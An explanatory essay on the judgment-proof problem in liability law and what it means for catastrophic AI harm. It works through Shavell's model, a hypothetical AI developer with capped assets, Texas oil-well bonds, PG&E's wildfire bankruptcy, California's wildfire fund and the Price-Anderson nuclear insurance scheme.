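# When AI harm would exceed what any developer could pay: liability, insurance and prohibition

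## Why the threat of a lawsuit stops working when harm exceeds assets

The judgment-proof problem is a weakness in liability law that appears when a person or firm could cause more harm than it could pay for. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof, meaning that it is unable to pay in full the damages that a court could award against it. Some writers reserve the term for defendants who own nothing. In economics it covers anyone whose assets fall short of the harm, from the owner of a nightclub that burns down to a drug company whose product turns out to have serious side effects. For firms with considerable assets the problem matters only where large catastrophes are possible, as Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.)

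Harm from AI may exceed what its developer could pay. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) compares possible AI disasters with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage. He argues that someone might use an AI system to release a worse virus or to attack infrastructure and do more damage than Katrina, and that no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) is likely to be able to pay for the result alone. The most extreme harm would be human extinction, after which nobody could sue.

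Lawyers and economists have proposed remedies including punitive damages, compulsory insurance, government fees and outright bans. Whether any of them would work depends on how ordinary liability fails. The basic economics of that failure is fairly simple and about forty years old.

### How liability deters

Tort law is the branch of civil law under which people sue those who have harmed them. Logue (1994), in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem*, distinguishes two goals for it: deterrence, because the prospect of paying leads potential injurers to take care, and insurance, because the payment covers the victim's loss. Compensatory damages, the money a court awards to cover that loss, serve both goals.

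The threat of a lawsuit deters a firm by making it count the expected cost of the accidents it causes (the probability of an accident multiplied by the damages) among its other costs. If a factory has a 1% chance of an explosion that would do $200 million of harm, its expected damages are $2 million. A valve that removes the risk is worth buying at $1 million but not at $3 million, both for the factory alone and for the factory and its neighbours taken together. The firm has a reason to find the valve even if no inspector knows it exists, provided that the amount the firm expects to pay equals the harm it expects to cause.

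Courts apply two main rules in deciding who pays for harm. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm he caused whether or not he was careless. Under negligence, he is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, and in the simplest economic version of the rule he pays nothing if he met the standard of care. If courts set that standard correctly and defendants can pay, both rules lead to the same precautions. But they differently affect how much of a risky activity people undertake, which economists call the level of activity. For a driver, care is how cautiously he drives each mile and activity is how many miles he drives. Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) explains that an injurer who must pay for every accident considers that cost when choosing both his care and his level of activity, whereas a careful injurer under negligence pays nothing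 for the accidents that still happen, so he continues the activity as long as it brings him any benefit.

Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose only the money they have invested in it. Accident victims can therefore claim against the company's assets but not against its owners' private wealth, unless a court "pierces the corporate veil" and holds a shareholder or parent company responsible.

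### Shavell's model

The standard account of what happens when assets run out comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let x be a firm's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, h the harm if one occurs, and y the firm's assets. More care makes an accident less likely, with diminishing returns. The total cost of the risk to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

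x + p(x)h

The efficient level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. At x*, the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x*)h = 1. Under strict liability, a firm that can pay full damages faces the same sum, so it also chooses x*.

Now let y be smaller than h. The firm cannot lose more than it has, so it minimises a different sum:

x + p(x)y

Suppose an injurer has assets y, could cause a larger harm h, and can lower the probability of an accident, p(x), by spending x on care. It stops spending where −p′(x)y = 1, when another dollar of care reduces its expected liability by only a dollar. Because y is smaller than h, it reaches that point sooner than it would if it could pay for the full harm, and so takes too little care. In Shavell's illustration, an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that brings liability of $100,000 the same as one that brings liability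 of $30,000. Shavell also proves that injurers with very low assets take no care, and that above this range care rises with assets.

How much danger this adds depends on how quickly care reduces the probability of an accident. If, for illustration, every further million dollars of care cut the remaining probability by the same percentage, the firm would stop spending at an accident probability inversely proportional to its assets. A firm that could pay only a tenth of the harm would run ten times the efficient risk, or take no care at all if its assets were low enough.

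The cap on losses also distorts firms' decisions about which activities to engage in. If an activity brings the firm a benefit b, the firm should engage in it only when b exceeds x* + p(x*)h, the full cost with proper care. The judgment-proof firm goes ahead whenever b exceeds x + p(x)y. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because the utility itself could lose only the $100 million.

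Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, analysed the incentives of injurers who could not pay, assuming that they were risk-neutral (concerned only with expected sums of money) and could not buy liability insurance. Shavell acknowledges that Summers published first, and notes that the article had not appeared when he wrote the first version of his own. Shavell added risk aversion, insurance and a separate treatment of activity. Risk neutrality may be an adequate assumption for companies, since Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral.

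### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer that can lose at most $130 billion is about to release a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $2 billion would halve that chance. Liability is strict, and we assume for now that every victim is certain to win in court.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
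| Chance of the accident | 1% | 0.5% | |
| Expected harm to society | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected loss to the developer | $1.3 billion | $0.65 billion | $0.65 billion |

A precaution that costs $2 billion would bring society $5 billion in benefits but save the developer only $0.65 billion, so the developer declines it. The developer would accept only if it had at least $400 billion at stake, because half of one per cent of $400 billion is $2 billion.

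The developer still has an incentive to spend on safety, and it would buy this precaution at $500 million. But because its assets are limited, it requires each dollar spent to prevent about $7.70 of expected harm, while a fully solvent firm buys any precaution that prevents more than $1. The developer will therefore buy cheap, highly effective precautions but skip expensive ones whose benefits are only a few times their cost.

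The example also shows how limited assets affect the decision to go ahead with a system at all. With the precaution in place, the system would cost society $7 billion, with $2 billion spent on the precaution and $5 billion in remaining expected harm. The developer skips the precaution and faces a cost of only $1.3 billion. It would therefore go ahead with a system that earns it $3 billion, even though the system exposes other people to $10 billion of expected harm.

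The developer has little reason to buy liability insurance, even though an insurer could pay what the developer could not. Without the precaution, a fair premium for covering the full $1 trillion would be $10 billion, and 87% of that would pay for losses the developer would never have borne. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral injurer whose assets fall short of the harm will buy no cover, and that a risk-averse one will buy none if its assets are below some critical level.

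Capped liability is even worse at encouraging firms to contain a disaster than at encouraging them to prevent one, unless containment would bring the harm down to something close to what they could pay. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes measures that make an accident less likely from measures that make it less severe, such as lifeboats and safety belts. Suppose the developer's $2 billion would leave the chance of an accident at 1% but limit the harm to $500 billion. Society again saves $5 billion in expected harm, but the developer saves nothing, because an accident would still take its whole $130 billion. In the paper's model, an injurer whose precautions reduce only the severity of an accident takes either the efficient level of care or none, and it takes none if its assets are too low.

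One effect encourages injurers to take more care. Shavell's injurers take care through effort, which leaves their assets untouched. When care costs money, each dollar spent on it is a dollar that claimants can't seize after an accident, so the injurer in effect gets a discount on care. The economist T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that, over some range of assets, this discount can lead a judgment-proof injurer to take too much care. But as Trout notes, the effect shrinks as the accident becomes less likely, and is close to nothing for rare catastrophes. In the example, the developer that spends $2 billion on the precaution has $128 billion left to lose instead of $130 billion. At an accident probability of 0.5%, that difference is worth $10 million to the developer.

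### Three separate failures

The problem discussed so far is that the firm cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, so its expected liability is too low for the risk it creates. Two other problems can arise, and a remedy for one of the three does not necessarily help with the others.

If the accident happens, the developer's $130 billion covers 13 cents of each dollar of harm, so victims may go uncompensated for the rest. This problem usually accompanies weak deterrence, and Friedman lists the two together as underdeterrence and undercompensation, but either problem can occur without the other. Shavell points out that well-informed victims could insure themselves against injurers who cannot pay, and that a publicly financed fund could compensate those who don't insure. Either would compensate victims without changing the firm's choice about the $2 billion precaution. The threat of prison,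 by contrast, might make a firm's managers more careful without compensating any victim.

AI could also cause human extinction, which would leave nobody to bring a claim or hear one. No developer would then pay damages, however large its assets. Extinction is the extreme case of an uninsurable risk, a risk of harm too large for any insurer or court judgment to cover.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan supply the formal distinction between a defendant who cannot pay and one who never has to. Earlier writers had used "judgment-proof" and "disappearing defendant" interchangeably for both. In their model a is the probability that a court holds the injurer liable after an accident, and in the basic case the injurer minimises

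x + a p(x) min{h, y}

where min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Insolvency puts a ceiling on the payment, while a value of a below 1 reduces every payment in proportion. In ordinary life a falls below 1 for mundane reasons. The cause of an illness may stay hidden for decades, the time limit for suing may expire, or the claim may be worth less than the lawyer's fee. The two problems can also compound each other. If victims of the invented accident had only an even chance of winning, the precaution would be worth $0.325 billion to the developer instead of $0.65 billion.

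The model assumes that a is above zero. In an extinction, a is zero, so the second term is also zero whatever the values of h and y, and liability gives the firm no reason to spend anything. Its managers would die along with everyone else, and they may well be careful for that reason. But that motive doesn't come from the threat of a lawsuit, and it reflects the value they put on their own lives and those of people they care about, which is a small part of what would be lost.

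Increasing the damages works against a defendant that can pay but sometimes escapes liability. Suppose that a developer able to pay $100 billion causes $50 billion in harm and has an even chance of avoiding liability. An award of $100 billion would bring its expected payment after the accident back up to $50 billion. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, as the typical solution for that case.

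Raising the award would not fix any of the three failures. Once an award exceeds $130 billion, the developer treats any larger figure as $130 billion, so tripling the award for the invented accident from $1 trillion to $3 trillion makes the precaution no more attractive. Victims would not benefit either, because they would hold larger claims on the same pool of money and recover a little over 4 cents of each dollar awarded. Where a is zero, the product stays zero however large the award is.

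### What the negligence rule changes

The analysis above assumes strict liability, under which a precaution only makes the firm less likely to have to pay. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard of care owes nothing, even for accidents that happen anyway, so it gains more from the same spending on precautions. Shavell therefore finds that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence. Injurers with very few assets are still careless, but some whose assets are less than the harm they might cause take efficient care under negligence when they would take too little under strict liability.

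Suppose the standard of care in the invented example requires the $2 billion precaution. A developer that takes it faces no further liability, while one that doesn't has a 1% chance of losing everything it has. The precaution is now worthwhile for any firm with more than $200 billion at stake, half the $400 billion that strict liability would require. A developer with $300 billion would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. The developer with $130 billion would still decline it, because a 1% chance of losing that sum is an expected loss of only $1.3 billion.

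This advantage may be partly an artefact of the model. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan object that, in practice, a careless defendant can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had taken proper care. Economists had mostly left out this causation requirement. When it is included, a negligent firm pays only for the accidents that care would have prevented, so its expected payment in Shavell's setting falls from p(x)y to [p(x) − p(x*)]y. The firm then makes the same choice as under strict liability. In the example, half of the accidents would occur even with the precaution, so the careless developer is not liable for them. Its expected liability for skipping the precaution falls from 1% to 0.5% of its assets, and the amount it would need to have at stake goes back up to $400 billion.

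Where care costs money that claimants could otherwise have seized, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that a firm taking too little care under strict liability may take even less under negligence. This is because the discount on care described earlier is worth less to a firm that is less likely to have to pay. The effect is tiny for rare catastrophes. In the example, the firm would need $398 billion at stake under strict liability and $400 billion under negligence. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, also concluded that the two rules create different incentives once the injurer cannot pay, and that the probability of having to pay differs between them.

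It is hard to say which version of negligence better describes an AI catastrophe, because that depends on whether a court could work out afterwards what would have happened if the developer had been careful. If it could not, and the developer bore the burden of proof, the simpler rule and its $200 billion threshold would fit better. If the victims bore the burden, many of them might fail to prove causation, and the threshold could rise above $400 billion. Both versions also assume that the court knows which precautions were worth taking. A developer that saw only a 50% chance that a court would treat a skipped precaution as careless would reduce its estimate of its expected liability by a further half.

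Even where negligence liability makes developers take the precaution, it does not stop them from releasing too many systems. Under the simpler rule, a developer with $250 billion at stake would spend the $2 billion on the precaution and then owe nothing for the remaining 0.5% chance of a trillion-dollar accident, which is $5 billion of expected harm. It would release any system that earned it more than $2 billion, although the full cost to society is $7 billion.

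## Firms that could not pay: Texas oil wells and PG&amp;E

Shavell's model predicts that firms with little to lose will be careless, and that raising the amount they stand to lose will make them take more care or give up the activity. Texas raised that amount in 2002 for thousands of oil and gas producers, most of them tiny. California had to deal with a single enormous utility, PG&E, after a fire started by one of its power lines destroyed a town.

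### Texas makes every producer post a bond

An oil or gas well needs plugging, usually with cement, once it stops producing. An unplugged well can leak oil, brine and gas, sometimes into drinking water. The operator has to pay for plugging when the well no longer earns anything, so an operator with no other assets may do better to go bankrupt and walk away. A well abandoned this way is called an orphan well.

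Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas's administrative records to measure how much this escape route mattered. Most of the state's producers had little to lose. According to the *Online Appendix*, 60% of the operators active in the six years before the reform had yearly revenue of about $250,000 or less, and a fifth had less than $27,000, while the largest took in $2.3 billion. Contaminating one source of drinking water does about $4 million of harm, according to an estimate Boomhower takes from a survey of what Texans would pay to prevent it.

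Texas had required bonds from some producers since 1991. In June 2001 the legislature, faced with a large stock of abandoned wells, extended the requirement to all producers. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, applied the new rule from March 2002, as each operator's yearly licence came up for renewal. The House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003), an analysis written for Texas legislators, lists the amounts. An operator could post a bond of $2 per foot of depth for each well, or a "blanket" bond for all its wells: $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for more than 10 but fewer than 100, and $250,000 for 100 or more. Operators could also post cash or a bank's letter of credit instead of a bond.

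### How a surety bond works

With a surety bond, a third party (the surety) promises to pay up to a set sum if a firm fails to meet its obligations, and the firm must then repay the surety. In Texas, an oil well operator pays a premium for the bond, and the state can claim on it if the operator fails to plug its wells and clean up the site. In a notice on its new bond forms, the Texas Railroad Commission (2002) said it would demand payment on the 121st day if the problem remained, and that the surety would then have 30 days to pay.

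A bond differs from ordinary liability insurance because the firm must repay whatever the surety pays out. An insurer absorbs the loss, which gives the insured firm less reason to avoid it (economists call this moral hazard). A solvent firm with a bond gains nothing by defaulting, and the surety loses money only when the firm is judgment-proof. The surety therefore has good reason to check how solvent the applicant is and how well it maintains its wells before signing.

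NASBP (2024), the trade association for surety bond sellers, advertises this screening to construction clients as "prequalification", alongside the bond's financial guarantee. For Texas drillers, the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that premiums depended on a firm's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. A driller with a bad record would have to improve or pay more. If no surety would cover it, it had to put up the cash or leave the business.

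Finding the cash is a serious obstacle for a tiny firm. An operator with one well 5,000 feet deep needed $10,000 of security, more than a third of a year's revenue for any firm in the smallest fifth. Posting it in cash ties up money that the firm may need to keep running. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) reports that M&K Oil, a family company in Wyoming, has had to post cash. Its chief executive said that the company had tried several times to buy a surety bond without success, and that he did not know why the market had changed. A surety may refuse a firm because the firm is dangerous, because it is small, or because the surety no longer wants business in that industry. Only refusals based on danger clearly make the public safer.

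### What happened after 2002

The Railroad Commission assigns renewal months, so operators could not choose when the new requirement would apply to them. Boomhower compared exits from the industry just before and just after the rule took effect. He also compared the output of firms that already had bonds during the rollout year with the output of firms that had not yet reached their renewal month.

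The requirement raised the yearly exit rate by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. Nearly all of the increase came from small firms. The table gives the share of operators that left in each year (March to February), among firms that had been producing since before 1997.

| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002 (rollout) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
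| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Small firms that stayed produced less. Output among the smallest 80% of operators fell by about 5% when the bond requirement began to apply to them, whereas licence renewals in neighbouring years had no measurable effect. Much of the lost production moved to other firms. Among the smallest 60% of operators, 15.6% of leases (the sites where a firm has the right to drill) passed to an unrelated operator in the rollout year, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. For their best leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Boomhower concludes that most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that disappeared was mainly high-cost, and its harm may have outweighed its value.

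Departing operators orphaned about 0.08 wells per lease before the requirement and about 0.025 once it applied to all operators. Statewide, new orphan wells fell from roughly 16 a month to roughly 3. Boomhower estimates that an orphan well does about $120,000 of harm, mostly through the risk to groundwater, but warns that the estimate rests on strong assumptions. On that estimate, thirteen fewer orphan wells a month would avoid about $19 million of harm a year.

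Pollution also fell. Violations of the state's water-protection rules dropped by about a quarter per lease, and by a third among the smallest 80% of firms. Well blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The study's results on exit and output are its most convincing, because they rest on renewal dates that firms could not manipulate. The pollution figures rest on a simpler comparison of the years before and after June 2001, when the legislature had passed the law but no firm yet had to comply. Operators may have cleaned up early to get better terms from a surety, but anything else that changed in Texas that summer could have had the same effect. Boomhower checked the other rules that the Railroad Commission adopted in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. When he compared Texas with Louisiana, the estimated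 fall in blowouts shrank to 51%. About half of the blowout records lack the permit number that would identify the operator, so the fall cannot be reliably attributed to small firms.

The price of bonds also makes the exit result harder to interpret. Supporters of a 2003 bill said bonds had become more expensive since the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to a House Research Organization summary. Some operators with safe wells may have left because the whole bond market had tightened. The comparison with Louisiana gives a similar effect on exit (7.5 percentage points), which rules out a national slump in oil as the cause, but it can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of bond prices in the year the law took effect.

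### Bonds that are too small

Texas law fixed in advance how much coverage firms needed, and many of the amounts were far below the cost of cleaning up. An operator with 99 wells could cover all of them with a $50,000 bond, or about $505 a well. Boomhower puts the state's average cost of plugging a well and cleaning up the site at $14,300. Summaries of his study often describe the law as more demanding than it was. UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, for example, says that firms needed insurance for clean-up costs exceeding their own assets.

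These small bonds had surprisingly large effects. One likely reason is that the firms with the fewest wells, which had the least to lose beforehand, had the most security per well. Another is that an operator without a bond lost its licence, so to keep producing it had to satisfy a surety every year. The business could be worth much more to an operator than the face value of the bond.

For a firm whose wells are running dry, though, the licence is worth little, and the size of the bond matters much more. If plugging a well costs $14,300 and abandoning it forfeits only $505 of the bond, the firm saves money by abandoning it. The surety also has less reason to be careful, since it stands to lose only $50,000 on an operator that could leave the state with a bill of $1.4 million. Regulators in several states told Capital & Main that they can demand larger bonds as wells stop producing, but by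 then the operator has less revenue to pay for one.

Legislators have reasons to leave bonds too small. Texas sets bond amounts by statute, so raising them takes a vote, and McFarland, a lawyer who writes about the industry, noted that the legislature had last revised them in 1991. New Mexico's minimum bond was $10,000, although cleaning up one well there costs at least $160,000 and sometimes millions, PB Oil and Gas Magazine reported. When officials proposed raising the minimum to $150,000, opponents objected that this would overburden small operators. The 2003 Texas bill would instead have made it easier for operators with clean records to pay a yearly fee in place of a bond. Its supporters wanted to protect small businesses, while its opponents objected that the fee might not cover even a quarter of the cost of plugging one well.

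Bankruptcy law fills only part of the gap. Clean-up duties survive bankruptcy and rank ahead of many other debts, according to IEEFA, an energy finance research group. In Texas, the state can claim an insolvent producer's assets even before lenders with collateral. This stops an operator from putting its assets out of the state's reach by pledging them all to a bank, but the state still recovers little if the firm has almost nothing left. Firms also tend to fail at the same time. In one year of the pandemic, 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas and left many abandoned wells, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*.

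### Handing the danger to a smaller company

A large firm can make itself judgment-proof for a particular risk by moving the risky work to a small company. If a chemical maker sells its most dangerous process to a contractor with few assets, people harmed by the process can sue the contractor but may have no claim against the chemical maker unless the law holds it liable too.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that firms in the United States were avoiding liability. They focused on hazards that take years to cause disease, because these give a company time to rearrange its affairs before anyone sues. In the early 1970s, courts had made such claims easier to win. If firms were avoiding liability, small companies should have multiplied fastest in the industries where workers faced the most serious hazards. Ringleb and Wiggins found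 that pattern, and estimated that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

The evidence is indirect, because a count of new small companies doesn't show that large companies created them or that the small ones were less careful. Small firms could have entered hazardous industries for other reasons, such as cheaper equipment or a shift towards subcontracting, so the result depends on how well the analysis accounts for those reasons. Ringleb and Wiggins claim only that divestiture may be a significant problem. Trout cites both their study and Boomhower's as strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect, a description that fits Boomhower's Texas study much better.

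Later work partly supports this account. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared unintended releases of toxic chemicals across American states that adopted strict liability for pollution at different times. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, but the effect varied with firm size. The law may have led small firms to specialise in riskier processes, because they were partly sheltered from liability, but it did not necessarily increase the number of small firms.

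Oil wells now allow a more direct test, because researchers can follow each one from owner to owner. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) traces hundreds of thousands of transfers of American wells between 1992 and 2023. Wells change hands more often as they age and earn less, and low-value wells are especially likely to go to low-value firms. A transferred well produces about as much as a similar well that kept its owner, but the new owner is less likely to plug it. If small firms took over old wells simply because they were better at running them, they would have no obvious reason to plug fewer. Over these three decades the worst wells tended to move toward smaller firms, whereas the Texas reform had moved good wells from small firms to larger ones in a single year.

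### PG&E's fires and bankruptcy

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies electricity and gas to about 16 million people in northern and central California. In October 2017, dozens of wildfires broke out across its territory, and the state fire agency traced many of them to the company's equipment. On November 8, 2018, a worn, nearly century-old hook broke on one of its transmission towers, dropping a power line that started the Camp Fire. The fire destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people.

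California's courts hold a utility strictly liable for property that its equipment damages, on the theory that the public benefits from the power lines and should share their costs. PG&E estimated that it might owe more than $30 billion for the two years of fires. It had about $1.4 billion of insurance for 2018. It filed for bankruptcy on January 29, 2019, listing assets of about $71 billion and debts of about $52 billion.

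The company settled for $25.5 billion: $1 billion for local governments, $11 billion for insurers that had already paid their customers' claims, and $13.5 billion for a trust that would compensate individual victims. The insurers received cash, but the victims' trust was to receive half of its money in PG&E shares, which gave it about 22% of the company. When PG&E left bankruptcy on July 1, 2020, its shares traded at around $9, so the trust's stake was worth about $4.3 billion instead of the $6.75 billion set in the settlement. Another bad fire could have reduced the value of the shares further. The price later recovered and the trust sold its shares, which let it raise its payments in stages from 30% of each approved claim to about 70%. Victims bore the shortfall even though PG&E survived and its old shareholders kept part of the company.

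In June 2020 PG&E also pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The court imposed the largest fine the law allowed, about $3.5 million, or roughly $41,000 for each death in the plea. No executive faced charges. A company can't go to prison, and this fine was about one seven-thousandth of the civil settlement. PG&E was already on probation at the time of the Camp Fire, after a jury convicted it of crimes connected with a 2010 gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people.

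PG&E's limited assets explain only part of what went wrong, although it is often treated as a textbook judgment-proof firm. In the summer of 2017 its shares were worth around $35 billion. Its owners therefore had roughly as much to lose as the fires would cost, and in Shavell's model a firm in that position takes close to the efficient level of care. Replacing the worn hook would have cost very little. Perhaps managers underestimated the danger, or gave too little weight to losses that would fall on shareholders. Having more to lose would not necessarily have fixed either problem, but an inspector who climbed the tower might have found the wear.

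### California's wildfire fund

California's other utilities faced the same liability, and investors worried that any of them could also go bankrupt. In July 2019, with PG&E still in bankruptcy, the state passed AB 1054, which created a fund of about $21 billion to pay wildfire claims against the three large private utilities that joined. Shareholders were to contribute half and customers the other half through a charge on their bills. PG&E could take part only if it resolved its bankruptcy by June 30, 2020, which put pressure on everyone, including the victims, to settle quickly.

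A utility must cover roughly the first $1 billion of claims in a year, mostly through insurance, and the fund pays the rest. The utility must repay the fund only if the state's utility regulator later decides that it did not act prudently. Repayment is usually capped at 20% of the equity invested in the utility's power lines, which comes to a few billion dollars for the largest utilities.

To get these terms, a utility needs a safety certificate, which requires an approved wildfire prevention plan, a safety committee on its board and executive pay tied to safety. The regulator presumes that a certified utility acted prudently unless someone raises serious doubt. A utility without a certificate can still draw on the fund, but it loses that presumption and the cap. A utility also loses the cap if it consciously disregarded the safety of others. AB 1054 therefore partly serves to prevent fires,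 although most of its money goes to paying for the damage they cause.

The fund's hardest case came in January 2025, when the Eaton Fire killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings near Los Angeles. Southern California Edison, the local utility, has acknowledged that its equipment may have caused the fire. The claims could use up the entire fund. In September 2025 California passed SB 254, which created a second fund of $18 billion for later fires, to be filled over many years. Shareholders and customers again split the cost, and the charge on customers' bills was extended to 2045. The law also ordered a study, due in April 2026, of other ways to pay for such disasters.

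### A rich firm and a rare loss

The Texas bonds worked on firms whose assets were small compared with the bond. For a rich firm, a bond smaller than its assets would add almost no incentive to take care. Suppose the developer in the invented example, with $130 billion to lose, had to post a $50 billion surety bond before releasing its system. After a trillion-dollar accident, the surety would pay $50 billion and then claim it back from the developer, which would lose its whole $130 billion with or without the bond. The $2 billion precaution would still save the developer only $0.65 billion. To change an AI developer's decision, a bond would have to exceed everything the developer owns, and somebody even richer would have to guarantee it.

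Sureties in Texas could also learn from experience, because thousands of operators were doing similar work and the state kept records of who had broken the rules. A surety asked to back a firm against an accident that has never happened would have no comparable record. It could still insist on inspections, but it would have to judge the danger from engineering and experiments, and it might refuse to back the firm, as sureties apparently did with M&K Oil.

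PG&E's case is closer in scale, and it shows that a rich firm's assets may guarantee little. The victims' trust had to wait for its PG&E shares to recover, even though the claims were only about as large as the company's market value. After the trillion-dollar accident, a fund the size of California's would pay about 2 cents per dollar of harm.

A larger fund would pay victims more but could make the developer less careful. If a fund paid for the whole accident, and the developer had to repay no more than 20% of its $130 billion, it would have $26 billion at stake. The precaution would then save it $0.13 billion, a fifth of what it saves without the fund. California withholds the cap from firms that don't earn a safety certificate, but that may be too weak an incentive for a very rare accident. Suppose the certificate required the $2 billion precaution. The developer would forgo the certificate,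 because its total expected cost would be $2.13 billion with it and would stay at $1.3 billion otherwise. A regulator would have to make the certificate a condition of releasing the system, much as Texas made the bond a condition of operating a well.

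## Nuclear power: capped liability, compulsory insurance and an industry pool

The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, before any large commercial reactor was running, whereas California created its wildfire fund after its largest utility had gone bankrupt. The Act limits what the industry can owe for a nuclear accident and requires reactor operators to carry insurance. Since 1975 it has also required all of them to help pay for a severe accident at any one plant. Several countries have copied parts of the Act, and Trout has proposed a version for AI.

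### Why companies would not build reactors

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but a severe accident could have produced claims far larger than any insurance on sale. In *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Hanson (2021) approved a draft report to Congress on this history while he chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. According to the draft, power companies and equipment suppliers said they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability. In 1956 insurers formed a pool with $60 million of cover, four times the most they had ever offered another American industry, but this was still too little for a severe accident.

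In Shavell's example, a utility builds a nuclear plant even though its assets are far below the harm it could cause. The companies of the 1950s could not have paid for the worst accident either, but they held back, probably because many of them had a large existing business to lose. A manufacturer such as General Electric earned most of its money outside nuclear power, and one accident at a customer's reactor could have bankrupted it.

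The 1957 Act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the next $500 million. Congress wanted to guarantee money for victims and to remove the threat of ruin that was keeping companies out of the industry. The Act's stated aims did not include making operators more careful.

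### The layers of cover

Congress later moved most of this burden from taxpayers to the industry. In 1975 it added retrospective premiums, which insured firms owe only after an accident, of up to $5 million per reactor. By November 1982 the country had 80 large reactors, and their promised premiums plus private insurance came to $560 million. That effectively ended the federal guarantee for large reactors. The cap has since risen with the premiums and the amount of insurance available.

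The current amounts come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers' pool, for the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
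| 5% surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Whomever Congress chooses | No set amount |

Owners pay the retrospective premiums in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full sum. The yearly limit exists because the premiums help victims only if owners can pay them. An analysis in the draft that Hanson approved found that the operators it studied could afford $20 million to $50 million a year per reactor. Above that range, smaller operators and those with several reactors might be unable to pay.

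Operators owe nothing beyond the cap. Congress promised in 1975 to review any disaster whose damages exceeded the cap and take whatever action it considered necessary, and in 1988 it set itself the goal of "full and prompt compensation". It has never specified an amount or a source of money.

The latest extension, which Congress passed in 2024, runs for forty years and lets the NRC bring new reactors into the scheme until December 31, 2065. The NRC had recommended only ten more years, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new kinds of reactor, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) explains.

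The scheme guarantees far more money than a single utility could, but it does little to make the operator at fault pay. If an accident did $16 billion of damage, each reactor's owner would owe about $163 million, whether the accident happened at its own plant or across the country. A precaution that prevented a dollar of expected harm in this layer would reduce the liability of the operator that paid for it by about one cent, and its competitors would get nearly all the remaining saving. Operators therefore have a reason to watch one another, but liability gives each little reason to spend money on safety at its own plant.

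### Who pays, and what victims must prove

Price-Anderson directs claims to the operator, which is known as channelling. A victim can claim from the company licensed to run the reactor without working out whether a bad design, a faulty part or a mistake in the control room caused the accident. The operator's cover also protects anyone else who might be legally liable, including the firms that designed, built and maintained the plant. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

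Insurers favour channelling because it limits what they could lose in one accident. If every supplier bought its own policy, an insurer could face claims on dozens of policies at once and would offer less cover on each. The drawback is that a supplier whose defective valve causes a meltdown has little to fear from the public's claims. The arrangement relies on operators to choose and supervise their suppliers.

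Liability also becomes strict after a serious enough accident. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a large release with severe consequences outside the plant, operators must waive most of their legal defences. Claimants must then prove their injury or damage, its cost, and that the released material caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Congress added this waiver in 1966 because many states had no strict liability rule for nuclear accidents. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause, so people whose cancers appear decades later can still sue.

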